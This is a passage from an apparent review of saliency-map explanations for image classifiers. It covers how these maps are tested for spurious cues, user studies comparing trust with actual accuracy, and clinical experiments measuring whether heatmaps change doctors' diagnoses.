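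Another useful test would be to add a different letter or a plain white patch of the same size. If those change the prediction just as often, the network is reacting to any bright mark and not to the "R" in particular. None of these tests needs a saliency map. They measure the effect across the whole set of images, and they can also show that a tag highlighted by the maps doesn't affect the model's predictions.

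The map gives a developer the idea of testing the letter. This can be valuable because a developer could not test every object in thousands of X-rays. But the person looking at the map still has to recognise that the highlighted object should not matter, which is easy for a printed letter but much harder for a patch of tissue.

Adebayo and colleagues advise developers who want to confirm a suspected cue to use images that contain it, and to make the map for the class that the cue accompanies. A developer who doesn't yet suspect a cue may do this by accident, because a cue that is common in the training images will usually appear in some of the images the developer inspects, as the letters did. The researchers' tests on images without the cue may therefore be somewhat too pessimistic about ordinary practice. Their results with blur are harder to dismiss, because a developer who sees the background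 marked on a map has little reason to test the background's sharpness.

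## Do people find the maps convincing?

A saliency map may persuade people that a model is sound even if it doesn't help them find the model's faults. Researchers usually measure this by asking people directly, and what the answers mean depends on the question asked.

### What a rating can show

To measure trust, studies ask people how far they would rely on the model or the map. More trust is an improvement only if it is justified, so a study has to compare the trust ratings with how well the model performs.

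Satisfaction combines how well people feel they understand a system with how pleased they are with the explanation. People can be wrong about how well they understand. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025), 96% of participants agreed, after instructions and two practice rounds, that they understood well how to judge a classifier from saliency maps. When they then predicted whether the classifier would be right, they were wrong on 37% to 40% of images, compared with about 50% for guessing.

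When people rate a map's sufficiency, they judge whether it gives enough information to understand a decision, but they can't easily tell what it has left out. For example, if a network could recognise either of two sheep and the map marks only one, the map will probably still look sufficient.

Asking people to compare maps side by side can detect small differences, but it only ranks the maps, so the winner may still be a poor explanation. Kares and colleagues cite a study with 20 participants who preferred Grad-CAM to LIME when they ranked the two. In Kares and colleagues' own study, each person saw only one kind of map, and the ratings for the two methods were almost the same.

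These measures can show that a map increased trust only if some people see no map, or a meaningless one. According to a review that Kares and colleagues cite, only about half of the studies with such a comparison found that explanations increased trust.

### Equal trust, unequal usefulness

Kares and colleagues randomly assigned 166 graduates in information and communication technology to Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw three photographs from one ImageNet class, each with its saliency map. They estimated what percentage of photographs in that class ResNet50 classified correctly, then predicted which of six more photographs it would get right. At the end they rated their trust and satisfaction from 1 to 5.

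| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the maps | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Trust in the classifier | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.27 |
| Satisfaction | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Average error when estimating accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions for single images | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
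| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |

The ratings did not differ significantly between methods. Grad-CAM users estimated the classifier's accuracy significantly better than the other two groups, but on single images they significantly outperformed only the LIME users. Guided backpropagation, however, scored best on four of seven mathematical measures, including deletion.

People may trust the three methods differently despite the equal ratings, because the confidence intervals for trust in the maps include differences of about a third of a point in either direction. Grad-CAM's advantage on the tasks may come partly from how the study displayed the maps. Grad-CAM's colours lay over a clearly visible photograph, while LIME showed the photograph only faintly and guided backpropagation did not show it at all. Everyone could see the original photograph above the map, which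 should have reduced this advantage but perhaps not removed it.

Kares and colleagues suggest that guided backpropagation may suit regulatory audits and other settings where faithfulness matters most, though they call the evidence inconclusive. This advice is hard to accept because guided backpropagation failed the test with randomised weights, and an auditor needs a map that depends on what the network has learned.

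They also tested whether better mathematical scores went with better estimates of the classifier's accuracy. Lower (better) deletion scores went with better estimates for guided backpropagation and LIME, but higher (better) insertion scores went with worse estimates for LIME. These results come from only 12 classes, so they may partly reflect which classes were easy to judge. Two measures of simplicity also disagreed about which method produced the simplest maps, and one of them may have been interpreted backwards.

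The study shows why a high insertion score for iGOS++ can't replace a test with people. It did not include integrated gradients or I-GOS, and its results do not predict how people would rate either method. Even if people trusted the two equally, one could still be more useful than the other.

### More trust in a less accurate model

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) kept the saliency method the same and changed how they trained the networks. The first network had ordinary training, and the second had adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network. The third had adversarial training plus a step that blurs the network's internal feature maps.

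They showed plain gradient maps from these networks to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. The students saw maps for 20 small images, half of them clothing pictures from Fashion-MNIST and half photographs from CIFAR-10. They rated each map from 1 to 5 on whether it gave enough information to understand the decision and on whether it made them trust the classification. Later the students saw the three maps side by side and chose the most comprehensible. The last two rows of the table come from tests without people.

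| Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as most comprehensible | 15% | 27% | 58% |
| Network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Faithfulness on CIFAR-10, ROAD (higher is better) | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

The students put more trust in the networks that made about twice as many mistakes on ordinary images. The extra trust is partly justified, because adversarial training raised their accuracy on deliberately altered CIFAR-10 images from 5% to 54%. But the students could not tell from a map how accurate a network was on either kind of image. They seem to have trusted a classification more because its map looked cleaner.

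The cleaner maps may still be accurate. They came from different networks, whose gradients may be less noisy, and their faithfulness scores were slightly higher. Trust ratings rose by about one point on a five-point scale, while the faithfulness score rose by only a few hundredths. The two scales aren't comparable, but there is little support for treating the rise in trust as a sign of a similar rise in faithfulness.

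Smoothing increased sufficiency more clearly than trust, which rose by only 0.06. People can evidently find a map more informative without trusting the model much more.

Students described the maps from ordinary training as "too noisy" and praised the smoothed ones because they matched the object better. Bhusal and colleagues also made integrated gradients maps for the same networks but tested them only by computer, so the students' ratings apply only to plain gradient maps.

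### Ratings of what a map reveals

In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues tested XRAI, which pools attributions from integrated gradients into regions. They compared it with Grad-CAM, with selections based on people's eye movements while classifying the pictures, and with outlines people drew around the areas they considered most relevant.

The researchers took 60 photographs of objects, indoor scenes and landscapes, and hid everything except the 5% that each method ranked highest. Participants saw a word such as "office", then the visible fragments of a photograph, and decided whether the two matched. In the stricter of two experiments, with 24 people, a wrong word always named a similar scene, such as "dining room" for an office. Thirty-two participants from one of these experiments then rated from 1 to 10 how well the fragments showed the correct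 category.

| Source of the visible 5% | Rating, objects | Rating, indoor scenes | Rating, landscapes | Errors, objects | Errors, indoor scenes | Errors, landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye movements | 9.4 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 4.0% | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Drawn outlines | 9.7 | 6.8 | 7.0 | 4.2% | 9.0% | 10.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 6.7 | 7.2 | 7.0 | 15.0% | 6.0% | 15.0% |
| XRAI | 8.6 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 7.5% | 16.2% | 19.4% |

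XRAI did better than Grad-CAM on objects and worse on indoor scenes. For lighthouses and windmills, Grad-CAM often showed the lower part and left out the more recognisable top. Indoors, Grad-CAM often showed the dishes on a dining table, while XRAI tended to pick single areas, such as the seat of a chair or a dark computer screen. These areas had clear edges, but people found them hard to identify without their surroundings.

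In the experiments by Müller and colleagues, the ratings agreed well with performance, unlike in the study by Kares and colleagues. This is probably because both concerned whether a fragment looked like an office, which people could see for themselves. Ratings of trust in a classifier concern what it will do on other images, which a person can't see. The experiments don't test whether people understood the network. Because most of each photograph was hidden, they also can't show whether an ordinary overlay would help.

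The researchers gave the same fragments to ResNet-152, the network that the maps explained. For objects, its top five predictions included the correct class for 50% of the XRAI fragments, 30% of the Grad-CAM fragments and 80% of the drawn outlines. It could not recognise the indoor scenes from any of the fragments. When the researchers enlarged the visible area to at least about a quarter of each indoor picture, the network did best with XRAI, which had been worst for people at 5%. This comparison is rough because the areas differ in size, but regions that puzzle people may still contain what a network needs.

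### Trust without better predictions

The group that developed I-GOS has warned against using trust to judge an explanation because, according to Li's 2021 retrospective, simple heatmaps often raised trust while people's predictions of the network's behaviour stayed the same or got worse. If trust rises while predictions get worse, a trust questionnaire would favour the more misleading explanation.

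Li bases this finding on the group's earlier work on XNN, not on I-GOS maps. XNN is a second network that condenses a classifier's internal features into a few concepts and shows each as a heatmap. *Embedding Deep Networks into Visual Explanations* (Qi, Khorram and Li, 2017), an early version of that work, made its heatmaps with Excitation Backprop and tested them only by computer, so the ratings must come from later studies. Li gives no figures for the rise in trust, so we cannot judge how large or consistent the effect was.

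The group's view of trust seems to have changed. The 2017 paper presents explanations as a way to overcome people's reluctance to rely on deep networks. Four years later, Li warns that people may put a lot of trust in incorrect explanations that they like, and recommends more objective tests. The retrospective also says that Excitation Backprop was not always reliable, despite its high score in the pointing game. The heatmaps that people trusted may therefore have been poor explanations, which would help account for the worse predictions.

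### What makes a map persuasive

How well a map matches the object seems to matter a great deal to whether people find it convincing. The most detailed evidence comes from *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2023), in which 90 people judged whether Grad-CAM maps captured an outlined object in a photograph. Each person saw only one type of display (a plain mask, contour lines or a coloured heatmap). Each screen showed nine versions of the same map with different display settings, and people selected every version they accepted.

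People accepted more versions of a map when it overlapped more with the object, but how many more depended on the display. Each 0.1 increase in overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, added about 0.9 accepted versions for contours, 0.8 for heatmaps and 0.4 for masks. One person accepted six of the nine heatmaps for a polar bear, while another, shown masks made from the same network and attributions, accepted only three. The heatmap showed a weaker colour at the bear's waist, which the viewer could overlook, while the mask cut the bear in two.

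People were also more willing to accept a map that covered too much than one that covered too little. This could favour methods that mark coarse regions over methods that mark only the decisive details. If a network recognises a dog by its ear alone, a map of the whole dog may look better than a correct map of just the ear.

Compactness also makes maps more convincing. Zhao and colleagues found that people were more likely to accept maps with mostly very high and very low values, which look almost like a solid shape. *Learning a Saliency Evaluation Metric Using Crowdsourced Perceptual Judgments* (2018) found that compact highlights and a clean background affected how people compared maps, and that fuzzy maps usually ranked lower. The maps in that study predicted where people look in a picture, not what a classifier uses, so the evidence is indirect. The paper also notes that colour choice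 can strongly affect how similar two maps appear.

The evidence that people prefer sharp edges is weaker than their reputation suggests. Kares and colleagues predicted that people would prefer guided backpropagation because they thought human perception favours edges over surfaces, but the ratings did not support the prediction. The students in Bhusal and colleagues' study often called the maps from adversarial training sharper but incomplete, and most preferred the smoothed version. Sharpness may help only when the highlighted shape also looks complete.

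Resolution is harder to assess because none of these studies varied it separately. A finer map can show small details, but it can also look more scattered. Müller and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which people classified image fragments more accurately when a method produced connected areas rather than scattered pixels. This suggests that connected areas help people, but a high-resolution map can have them too.

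A map may also persuade people by suggesting a sensible reason for a mistake. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a network that mistook an acoustic guitar in a photograph for an electric one. The LIME map highlighted the fretboard, which both instruments have. They argue that this increases trust in the classifier despite its wrong answer, because the mistake looks reasonable. The argument is plausible, but they did not measure trust for this example. The map would be just as reassuring if the network had made the mistake for a different reason that the map failed to show.

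### Are I-GOS maps easier to read than integrated gradients?

The claim that integrated gradients maps are too diffuse for people has some support, but the problem is more that the important pixels are scattered than that the importance is spread evenly. Kapishnikov and colleagues developed Guided IG because of the stray pixels. Müller and colleagues, who tested only XRAI, say integrated gradients maps are hard for people to interpret because they are sparse and fragmented. Bhusal and colleagues found that integrated gradients was more concentrated than the plain gradient. On a scale where 1 means that a single pixel has all the attribution, integrated gradients scored 0.61 on CIFAR-10 and the plain gradient scored 0.49, both for the network with ordinary training.

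Part of the problem may be how the maps are displayed. Payne, Patrick and Fernandez argue in *Visualizing and Generalizing Integrated Attributions* that the usual way of turning integrated gradients into a picture is ambiguous and hides information. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019), who include some of the method's inventors, proposed changes to the display in *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions* and tested them in a user study. They wanted to make the pictures safer for tasks such as medical diagnosis. A comparison that displays integrated gradients poorly would therefore be unfair to the method.

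The only evidence from people that bears on the claim is a experiment by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, and it is weak. People recommended a properly working dog classifier less strongly when they saw integrated gradients maps than when they saw plain gradient or SmoothGrad maps. This may mean that the integrated gradients maps were less convincing. But people were rating the classifier rather than the maps, and plain gradient maps are usually noisy too, so scattered pixels can't be the whole explanation.

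We have only indirect reasons to expect people to find I-GOS maps readable. The smoothness penalty produces connected regions, and I-GOS did well in Qi and colleagues' pointing game, which means its brightest point often falls on the object. Both properties seem to make maps more persuasive. But people tend to dislike maps that cover too little of the object, as an I-GOS mask does when it marks only fragments of an insect's legs.

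There appear to be no published studies in which people rated I-GOS or iGOS++ maps for trust, satisfaction or sufficiency, or chose between them and integrated gradients. The students in Shitole and colleagues' experiment rated their confidence in their own answers, not the maps. Xing and colleagues themselves judged whether maps from their adapted version of iGOS++ made sense, but they knew which method had produced them.

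Researchers could compare the two methods directly with a fairly simple study. They could show people integrated gradients and I-GOS maps for the same predictions, in the same colours and resolution, along with a lightly blurred integrated gradients map to separate the effect of smoothness from the effect of the method. They would also need a faulty model and a group that sees no maps. If I-GOS maps raised trust in the faulty model as much as in the sound one, they would be persuading people whether or not the model worked properly.

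## What saliency maps do for clinicians

Doctors may get more from a saliency map than most people because they know which parts of a scan should matter. The most direct evidence on integrated gradients comes from an experiment with eye doctors.

### Eye doctors with and without the map

In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading* (2019), Sayres, Taly and colleagues gave ten ophthalmologists 1,796 retinal photographs from 1,612 patients with diabetes. The ophthalmologists graded diabetic retinopathy on a five-level scale, from no disease to the most severe form. Sayres and colleagues compared these grades with ones that specialists had agreed on after resolving any disagreements.

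Each doctor read each photograph only once, so memory of an earlier reading could not affect the results. The doctor saw the photograph alone, with a bar chart of the model's scores for the five levels, or with both the bar chart and an integrated gradients heatmap. The difference in results between the last two conditions is the effect of the heatmap.

The table shows how well the doctors identified moderate or worse disease. Sensitivity is the share of these cases they caught, and specificity is the share of other cases in which they ruled it out. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

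| Condition | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 79.4% (72.3–86.5) | 96.6% (95.9–97.4) |
| Model's grades | 87.5% (85.1–89.9) | 96.1% (95.5–96.7) |
| Model's grades and heatmap | 88.7% (84.9–92.5) | 95.5% (94.8–96.1) |

The grades account for most of the improvement. Modern Retina's *Image-reading accuracy Increases with deep-learning DR algorithms*, which reports a presentation by one of the researchers, adds that 70% of the photographs showed no disease, so at most 30% showed moderate or worse disease. On these figures, the grades helped doctors find at most 24 more cases per 1,000 photographs. Adding the heatmap helped them find at most 4 more and caused at least 4 more false alarms, and these small differences could be due to chance.

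With the grades and the heatmap, doctors judged the exact level of disease more accurately for patients with the disease (p < 0.001) but less accurately for patients without it (p = 0.006). Both comparisons seem to be with unaided reading, so they don't separate the effect of the heatmap from that of the grades. Still, a heatmap could plausibly cause errors in patients without the disease, because it usually highlights something even in a healthy eye, and a doctor may mistake the highlighted spot for a lesion.

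Taly, Joseph and colleagues (2019), in *Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading*, seem to describe an earlier version of the same experiment, with nine doctors and 1,804 photographs. For patients with the disease, the doctors chose the exact level 47.5% of the time unaided, 56.9% with the model's grades and 61.5% with the heatmap as well. The model alone was right 57.5% of the time. The extra 4.6 percentage points with the heatmap would be worthwhile, but each of the doctors' figures has a margin of error of about 5.5 points.

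In most cases, the heatmap brought no benefit beyond the grades. According to Taly and colleagues, it did help when the patient had some disease and the model was uncertain, when the photograph was poor, and when severe disease came with signs that doctors often miss, such as scars from laser treatment. In such cases, a map could well help by drawing attention to something the doctor had overlooked. A new experiment would need to confirm these benefits, since differences between small groups of cases can easily arise by chance.

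Seeing the model's grades could also lead doctors to reconsider their diagnoses. *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models* (Sayres and Krause, 2018) shows a photograph of moderate disease that two of three unaided doctors marked as healthy. The model also scored "no disease" highest, but gave some weight to "moderate". All three doctors who saw these scores, without a heatmap, chose the right level. Robert Chang, an ophthalmologist not involved in the research, told the American Academy of Ophthalmology that it showed a "second opinion effect", in which doctors do better with help from a system that acts like another doctor.

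The doctors' gains depended on their training. Chief Healthcare Executive's *Google Finds that AI Can Improve Ophthalmologist's Accuracy* reports accuracy of 46.3% for unaided general ophthalmologists, 62.3% for unaided retina specialists and 57.9% for the model. These figures are probably for patients with the disease, since Taly and colleagues report a similar model accuracy, 57.5%, for those patients. With help, the general ophthalmologists were as accurate as the model, and the specialists were more accurate than it.

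The doctors' confidence rose when they saw the grades and rose again when they also saw the heatmap, although the heatmap made little difference to their accuracy in most cases. They also took longer to read each image, by 10 to 30 seconds according to Nale (2018), which reports on an early presentation of the results. That would add roughly three to eight hours per 1,000 photographs. The doctors got faster during the experiment, especially with the heatmap, so some of the extra time may disappear with practice.

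### Good ratings and weaker effects on decisions

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies of explanations for medical images, not including the experiment by Sayres and colleagues. In 37 of the studies, the explanations were saliency maps or other scores for how important parts of the input were. Grad-CAM appeared in 20 studies and integrated gradients in six.

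The table counts the studies that explicitly measured each outcome, for all kinds of explanation.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 |
| Usefulness in practice, as clinicians rated it | 22 | 20 |
| Decisions or diagnostic accuracy | 34 | 23 |
| Safety, such as resisting the model's mistakes | 6 | 2 |

Ud Din and colleagues conclude that saliency maps tend to improve clinicians' opinions more than their decisions. They base this mainly on the more rigorous studies. The counts across all the studies barely support it, since 68% found better decisions and 73% found more trust. Only eight studies had a low risk of bias, and about two thirds of the studies involved ten or fewer clinicians.

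The count of positive results for decisions also overstates how much the explanations help. Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024) asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade gliomas, a type of brain tumour, on 25 MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, rose to 87.7% when they saw the model's prediction, and reached 88.5% when they then saw SmoothGrad maps as well. Ud Din and colleagues list this as a positive result because of the overall rise of 6 percentage points, but the prediction accounts for 5.2 of those points, and the remaining 0.8 was not statistically significant.

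The maps led some neurosurgeons to change their answers, and 31% of these changes were wrong. If all the other changes corrected a mistake, a net gain of 0.8 points means that the neurosurgeons changed only about 2% of their answers, so the maps had little effect, good or bad.

Other experiments in the review were even less favourable. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak tested several displays with 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer. The clinicians were less accurate when the display showed where the model located the tumour than when it showed only the simplest output. Gulum and colleagues showed ten radiologists saliency maps of prostate scans, made with several methods including integrated gradients. The radiologists found the maps hard to interpret and of no clinical use, mainly because the maps marked the wrong places.

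Carlile and colleagues tested Grad-CAM in a working emergency department, where 45 doctors used it with a model for detecting COVID-19 pneumonia on chest X-rays. The doctors did not change their diagnoses. This is valuable evidence from real practice, but we can learn little from it about the maps in particular, because the doctors may have ignored the model's predictions too.

Ud Din and colleagues see more promise in explanations based on examples, such as counterfactuals, which are versions of the image altered to change the model's prediction. Their strongest evidence is an experiment in which 118 people preferred counterfactuals to maps from LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation. But they acknowledge that the participants were not medical experts, so doctors might judge the explanations differently.

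### Separating the map from the prediction

Many studies cannot show what a map contributes because they have no condition in which clinicians see only the model's prediction. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026), three radiologists read 912 CT images, first without Grad-CAM and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster. But they had already seen every image once, which could explain part of both improvements. If the heatmap came with any information about the model's prediction, that could explain more. Using different images in each condition, and adding a third condition with the prediction but no heatmap, would have ruled out both explanations.

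A study also has to include cases in which the model is wrong and report them separately. Otherwise a map can look helpful only because it leads doctors to agree with a model that is usually right.

Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025) met both requirements in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*. They asked 31 medical geneticists to classify 18 photographs of children's faces as one of five genetic syndromes or "unaffected". The model was wrong on a third of the photographs. The geneticists first answered unaided. Then 18 of them saw the model's probabilities, and the other 13 saw the probabilities with a DeepLIFT map and scores for the importance of the eyes, nose and mouth. The table shows how their answers changed, with confidence on a five-point scale.

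| Change after seeing the model's output | Prediction alone | Prediction and maps |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, model right | +19.0 points | +14.6 points |
| Accuracy, model wrong | −21.3 points | −20.5 points |
| Accuracy, all photographs | +5.6 points | +3.1 points |
| Confidence, model right | +0.30 | +0.41 |
| Confidence, model wrong | −0.06 | −0.15 |

The maps did not significantly improve accuracy. A wrong model prediction lowered accuracy by about 21 percentage points, with or without the maps.

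The average gain in accuracy that a study reports also depends partly on how often the model is right about the chosen cases. If the model had been wrong on only a tenth of the photographs and the geneticists had reacted in the same way, the prediction alone would have raised their accuracy by 15 points instead of 5.6.

Sümer and colleagues suggest that the maps made the geneticists more critical of wrong predictions, because their confidence fell further. That could help in a clinic, where a doctor who is unsure can order more tests. But the difference in confidence was small and uncertain, and the geneticists' answers didn't get noticeably better.

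A map can highlight a useful clue that doctors don't recognise. In one photograph, the child had Kabuki syndrome, but the model gave 22q11.2 deletion syndrome a probability of 89.5%. The map highlighted the eyebrows, which can look distinctive in Kabuki syndrome. The geneticists who saw the map lost more accuracy on this photograph than the group without it. A specialist on the research team thought that many clinicians may not know about the eyebrows and that the highlighting may have distracted them. In another case, the map highlighted the downward slant of the eyes, a classic sign of Noonan syndrome, and the group with maps improved more.

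Most of the geneticists did not like the maps. On a scale from −2 to 2, the group that saw them rated the predictions 0.54 on average and the maps −0.44, and more than a third of the map ratings were the lowest possible. Ud Din and colleagues cite this trial as evidence of high satisfaction with saliency maps, which appears to be a mistake. It matters because the trial is one of the two rigorous studies they use to show that clinicians view such maps favourably, the other being a survey of 97 clinicians who gave Grad-CAM good ratings.

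Larger experiments also give little reason to expect saliency maps to protect doctors from a model's mistakes. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues collected 2,760 decisions about mammograms from 92 radiologists. Heatmaps, with or without numerical details, did not reduce the radiologists' reliance on wrong suggestions. The researchers designed these explanations by hand, so the result shows how doctors react to heatmaps, not how good any particular method is. Nagendran and colleagues tracked doctors' eye movements and found that the doctors paid no more attention to explanations when the advice was unsafe.

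### Why surgeons preferred to see uncertainty

In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026) asked 47 neurosurgeons what they would want from a system that outlines important structures during pituitary surgery. The surgeons saw one still image from an operation with five different additions to the outlines and rated each addition from 1 to 5.

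| Display | What it tells the surgeon | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty map | How sure the model is at each point | 4.18 |
| Certainty score | How sure it is about each structure | 4.08 |
| Scene similarity score | How closely the scene resembles the training images | 3.80 |
| Nearest neighbours | Two similar training images | 3.68 |
| Saliency map | Which areas mattered most to the model | 3.62 |

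The saliency map had the lowest rating, but the differences between the bottom three displays were not statistically significant. When the surgeons ranked the displays, they placed the nearest neighbours below the saliency map, but they did not rank the saliency map significantly higher than the plain outlines.

The surgeons' main objection was that a saliency map shows which parts of the image affect the model's output but not how certain that output is. A surgeon working close to a major artery needs to know whether the outline of the artery might be wrong. The certainty map was more useful for this because it could show where to be careful or check with another instrument. Some surgeons said the saliency map helped them understand how the model worked, but they did not see how it would help with decisions or training.

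Another complaint was that the map highlighted the most obvious boundaries rather than the areas between structures, where surgery is most dangerous. This is weaker evidence about real saliency maps, because Khan and colleagues drew all the displays by hand with plausible, invented values, and a computed map might have highlighted different areas. The preference for certainty is stronger evidence because it concerns the kind of information each display provides, but it too comes from a single image, and nobody had to make a decision. Surgeons might also trust a certainty score too much when the model is confident and wrong.

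### Comparing maps with radiologists' markings

A map meant to direct a doctor's attention should at least mark the right place. A benchmark tested seven methods on chest X-rays, including integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, such as fluid around the lungs, on a test set of 668 X-rays. Three other radiologists then marked the same findings, which gave the researchers a human standard to compare the maps with.

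All seven methods did significantly worse than the radiologists overall. Grad-CAM was generally the best of them, but its overlap with the outlines was 24% lower than the radiologists'. Its brightest point fell inside the outline 29% less often than the point a radiologist chose. The gap in overlap was widest for lung lesions, at 76%. Small findings and irregularly shaped ones were the hardest, perhaps because the program stretches Grad-CAM's coarse map over an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide.

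But for consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM maps overlapped with the outlines more than twice as much as the radiologists' own markings did. Radiologists often disagree about where such a finding ends, so a low overlap does not always mean that a map is wrong. Even for an enlarged heart, the finding they agreed on most, their overlap was only 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1.

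The maps could be poor even when the model's predictions were good. The model scored 0.969 at detecting medical devices such as pacemakers and tubes, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is random guessing. But the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on a device only about 36% of the time.

A result like this could mean that the model recognises patients with devices from something else in the X-ray, in which case the map is correct and the developers should examine the model. Or the model may be using the device while the map marks the wrong place, in which case rejecting the model would be a mistake. The model and the map could also both be at fault. The benchmark cannot distinguish between these cases because it compares the map only with the radiologists' markings.

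Changing the X-ray can help show whether the map or the model is at fault, as it did with the printed letters that misled a pneumonia classifier. Suppose the model detects a pacemaker but the map highlights the shoulder. A developer can cover each area in turn and check whether the predicted probability of a pacemaker falls. If it falls only when the pacemaker is covered, the map was probably misleading, but if it falls only when the shoulder is covered, the map has probably revealed a real fault in the model.
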